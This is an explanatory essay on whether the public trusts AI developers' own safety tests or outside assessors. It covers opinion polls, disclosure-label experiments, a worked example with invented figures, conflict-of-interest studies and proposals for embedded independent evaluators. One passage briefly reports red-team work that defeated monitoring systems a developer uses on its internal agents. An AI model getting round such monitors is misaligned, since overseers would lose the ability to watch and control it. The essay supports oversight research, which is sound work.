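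In the same Verasight poll, 89% wanted the law to make AI companies publish their safety-test results, with almost equal support among Democrats (90%) and Republicans (88%). But when asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Many people apparently want the results to be public but do not feel able to say who should judge them.

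People also agree little on who should monitor the companies. In a survey by Just Capital, a non-profit that studies what the public expects of companies, 23% chose a federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which was the most popular choice. Another 18% chose an industry coalition, and 20% were not sure.

Americans don't clearly trust the government with AI either. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly, though more people distrusted each than trusted it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Verasight's result, because using AI responsibly is a different job from judging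 whether a model is safe.

These polls all measure preferences. To find out whether people would believe a result more if their preferred tester reported it, researchers need to present the same result from different sources.

### Experiments with labels and notices

In an early study of certification labels for AI, Nicolas Scharowski and others (2023) combined interviews with a survey. People trusted AI systems more, and were more willing to use them, when a label showed that the systems had passed an independent audit. The effect was stronger when more was at stake. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy, but concerns about how well a system performs were harder to address. Most AI safety tests concern what a model does, so a label may reassure people less about what those tests cover.

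The study compared a label with no label, so it can't establish that people trusted the audit because it was independent. An equally prominent assurance from the company might also have raised trust.

Labels can lower trust too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the label "AI-generated" made people rate news headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. In another experiment, readers trusted articles with such a label less, even though they judged them accurate and fair. Listing the sources behind the articles reduced this effect.

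Prajod and colleagues then tested how much detail a notice should contain. They gave 40 people short news articles from an invented outlet, produced with varying amounts of help from ChatGPT. Some articles had no notice, some had a single line about the use of AI, and others had a longer notice. The longer notice described the steps in which AI had helped, said that people had checked the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

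Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the longer notice. Readers checked an article's sources more often with either notice, and most often with the longer one. Yet around two-thirds of participants said they preferred the longer notice. Most of those who preferred the one-line notice wanted to be able to open further details.

This is indirect evidence about AI developers, because the notices concerned how a news outlet used AI and contained no safety results. The study was small, and the researchers told participants to read each notice, though many ordinary readers would skip them. The longer notice differed in several ways, so it is unclear which sentence worried people.

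Still, the readers' caution was reasonable. The longer notice for the mostly AI-written articles said that human editors had reviewed the final version, but the researchers used those articles without human edits, except for deleting a paragraph when an article was too long. Readers had no way to check this claim, but they could check the sources, and did so more often.

### Why a fall in trust can be right

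People should trust a developer more when the evidence of safety is good and less when it is bad. A law that makes companies publish honest results should therefore sometimes lower trust in a developer, so a rise in average trust would be a poor measure of the law's success.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 80% of new models are safe enough to release and that a hospital choosing a model knows this. Before it reads anything, it should be 80% confident in any given model. A report should change its confidence only to the extent that safe and unsafe models would receive different reports. If a share *a* of safe models and a share *b* of unsafe models receive a pass, the hospital's confidence after a pass should be

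0.8*a* / (0.8*a* + 0.2*b*)

Developers have a reason to be lenient with their own models. Suppose they pass 70% of the unsafe ones, while an outside assessor passes only 20% but also fails slightly more of the safe ones.

| Who reports | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 98% | 70% | 85% | 21% |
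| Outside assessor | 95% | 20% | 95% | 20% |

A pass from the developer should raise the hospital's confidence by 5 percentage points, and a pass from the outside assessor by 15. A fail is about equally convincing from either, because a developer has little reason to fail a safe model. A developer can therefore lose a lot of trust by publishing its own bad results and gain very little by publishing good ones.

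The hospital's average confidence stays at 80%, but the hospital can now tell which models are more likely to be safe. The outside assessor passes 80% of models, which leaves the hospital 95% confident in those and 20% confident in the rest. If the hospital had been too trusting at first, for example by assuming that 95% of models were safe, honest reports should lower its average confidence.

An experiment could test directly for warranted trust by showing some people a good safety test result and others a bad one. Researchers would tell half of each group that the result came from the developer and the other half that it came from an outside assessor. The more useful source would be the one with the larger difference in trust between good and bad results. A survey asking people how much they trust AI companies would not measure that difference, nor would an experiment that used only good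 results.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Some disclosures cover the source's motives and contain no test results, such as a developer's statement that it paid for an evaluation or that its own staff carried it out. An experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore suggests that this kind of disclosure can backfire.

Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely gave each of them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. Only some participants learned about this conflict of interest.

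Advisers who had to disclose the conflict gave more biased advice than those whose conflict stayed hidden. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates were less accurate on average than without disclosure. As an invented example, suppose the jar contains $20. An adviser with a hidden conflict suggests $24, and the other person accepts it. When the adviser has to disclose the conflict, the suggestion rises to $30 and the other person subtracts only $3, so the error grows from $4 to $7.

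The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. They may also have expected people to discount the advice and raised their suggestions to compensate. An AI developer that admits a test was internal could, for the same reasons, describe the result more favourably.

Developers have more to lose than strangers in a laboratory because they publish repeatedly, rivals and researchers check some of their claims, and SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. A developer can't remove its own interest in releasing a model, but it can give the testing to an outside assessor, who can refuse the developer's money.

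### Organisations that reveal their own failures

Disclosure may help an organisation most when it is the first to report its own failure. Researchers call this "stealing thunder" and first studied it in mock trials, where a lawyer mentioned the damaging facts about a client before the other side could. In later experiments on companies in a crisis, people generally found a company more credible if it announced the problem itself than if they heard about it from someone else. In some experiments, they also considered the problem less serious.

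The gain in credibility may be warranted, since a company that volunteers bad news has given some evidence of honesty. The second effect is more worrying, because a security breach is equally dangerous whoever announces it. A developer could also volunteer minor failures to build a reputation for candour and keep quiet about a major one. Voluntary and compulsory accounts can both omit important facts, as Cruise's first reports to officials about its robotaxi crash did when they left out the dragging.

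These experiments therefore give companies a reason to disclose failures early, but give readers little help in judging whether a company's account is complete. Checking that requires someone outside the company to have access to its records.

### The case for outside assessors who can publish

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust, because some details need to stay confidential and outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. Outside assessments already exist, but developers can strongly influence when they happen, what they cover and whether they are published.

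The power to block publication can make even a strict assessor less informative. In the invented example, the outside assessor passed 20% of unsafe models. Suppose a developer hires three equally strict assessors, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only a favourable report. The chance that at least one of them passes an unsafe model is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

The hospital should then be only about 89% confident after seeing a pass, instead of 95%, but it can make that adjustment only if it knows the other two reports exist. Some New York City employers similarly paid for bias audits and then declined to post them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry, and explore payment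 arrangements that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. If auditors with a conflict of interest behave like the advisers in the coin experiment, the waiting periods and payment arrangements matter more than the disclosure.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its employees have, usually in its offices. At least every three months, the evaluators would publish a detailed report on what they examined, their findings and evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would see the report first and could redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction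 affected the conclusions.

This would address a weakness of SB 53, under which the developer decides what to redact. Two early assessments suggest that such access is practical. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. But they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

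The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge several reasons why a developer might hesitate:

- Evaluators in the office could come across trade secrets unrelated to their work. A company could supervise them, keep them away from other projects and restrict what they take with them.
- They might discover misconduct that leads to lawsuits or bad publicity. Clear rules on publication and redaction can reduce this risk but cannot remove it.
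- The work takes time from the company's staff. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce the cost.

A right to publish might also make employees less frank. An engineer may tell a colleague about a weak safeguard but hesitate to tell someone who will describe it in a public report. Confidential interviews would help, but in a small team other employees could easily guess who had spoken.

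The two papers differ on how much of a report the public should see. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors and companies publish summaries or redacted versions, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators see the full report. Charnock and colleagues want the detailed report itself to be public. A summary is easier to read and less likely to help an attacker, but it gives other experts less evidence for challenging the evaluators. Both papers say outside assessment is needed, but they share four authors, so their agreement is not fully independent. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that assess AI models and could benefit from more demand for their services.

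An assessor with a contractual right to publish may still soften a report if the company can decide not to invite it back. A law can make access depend less on the company's goodwill. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance independently. The developer still chooses the auditor, so the auditor has some reason to please the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a separate body that could withdraw accreditation from poor auditors, similar to the body that oversees the auditors of American company accounts.

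Readers would also need to know how thorough an assessment was. "Independent experts tested this model" could describe an afternoon with a public chatbot or months of work inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At higher levels, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word. Only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception by the developer, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. The paper also recommends that audit findings expire when the system changes enough to undermine them. People who prefer independent testers may therefore expect more certainty than any outside assessor can currently give.
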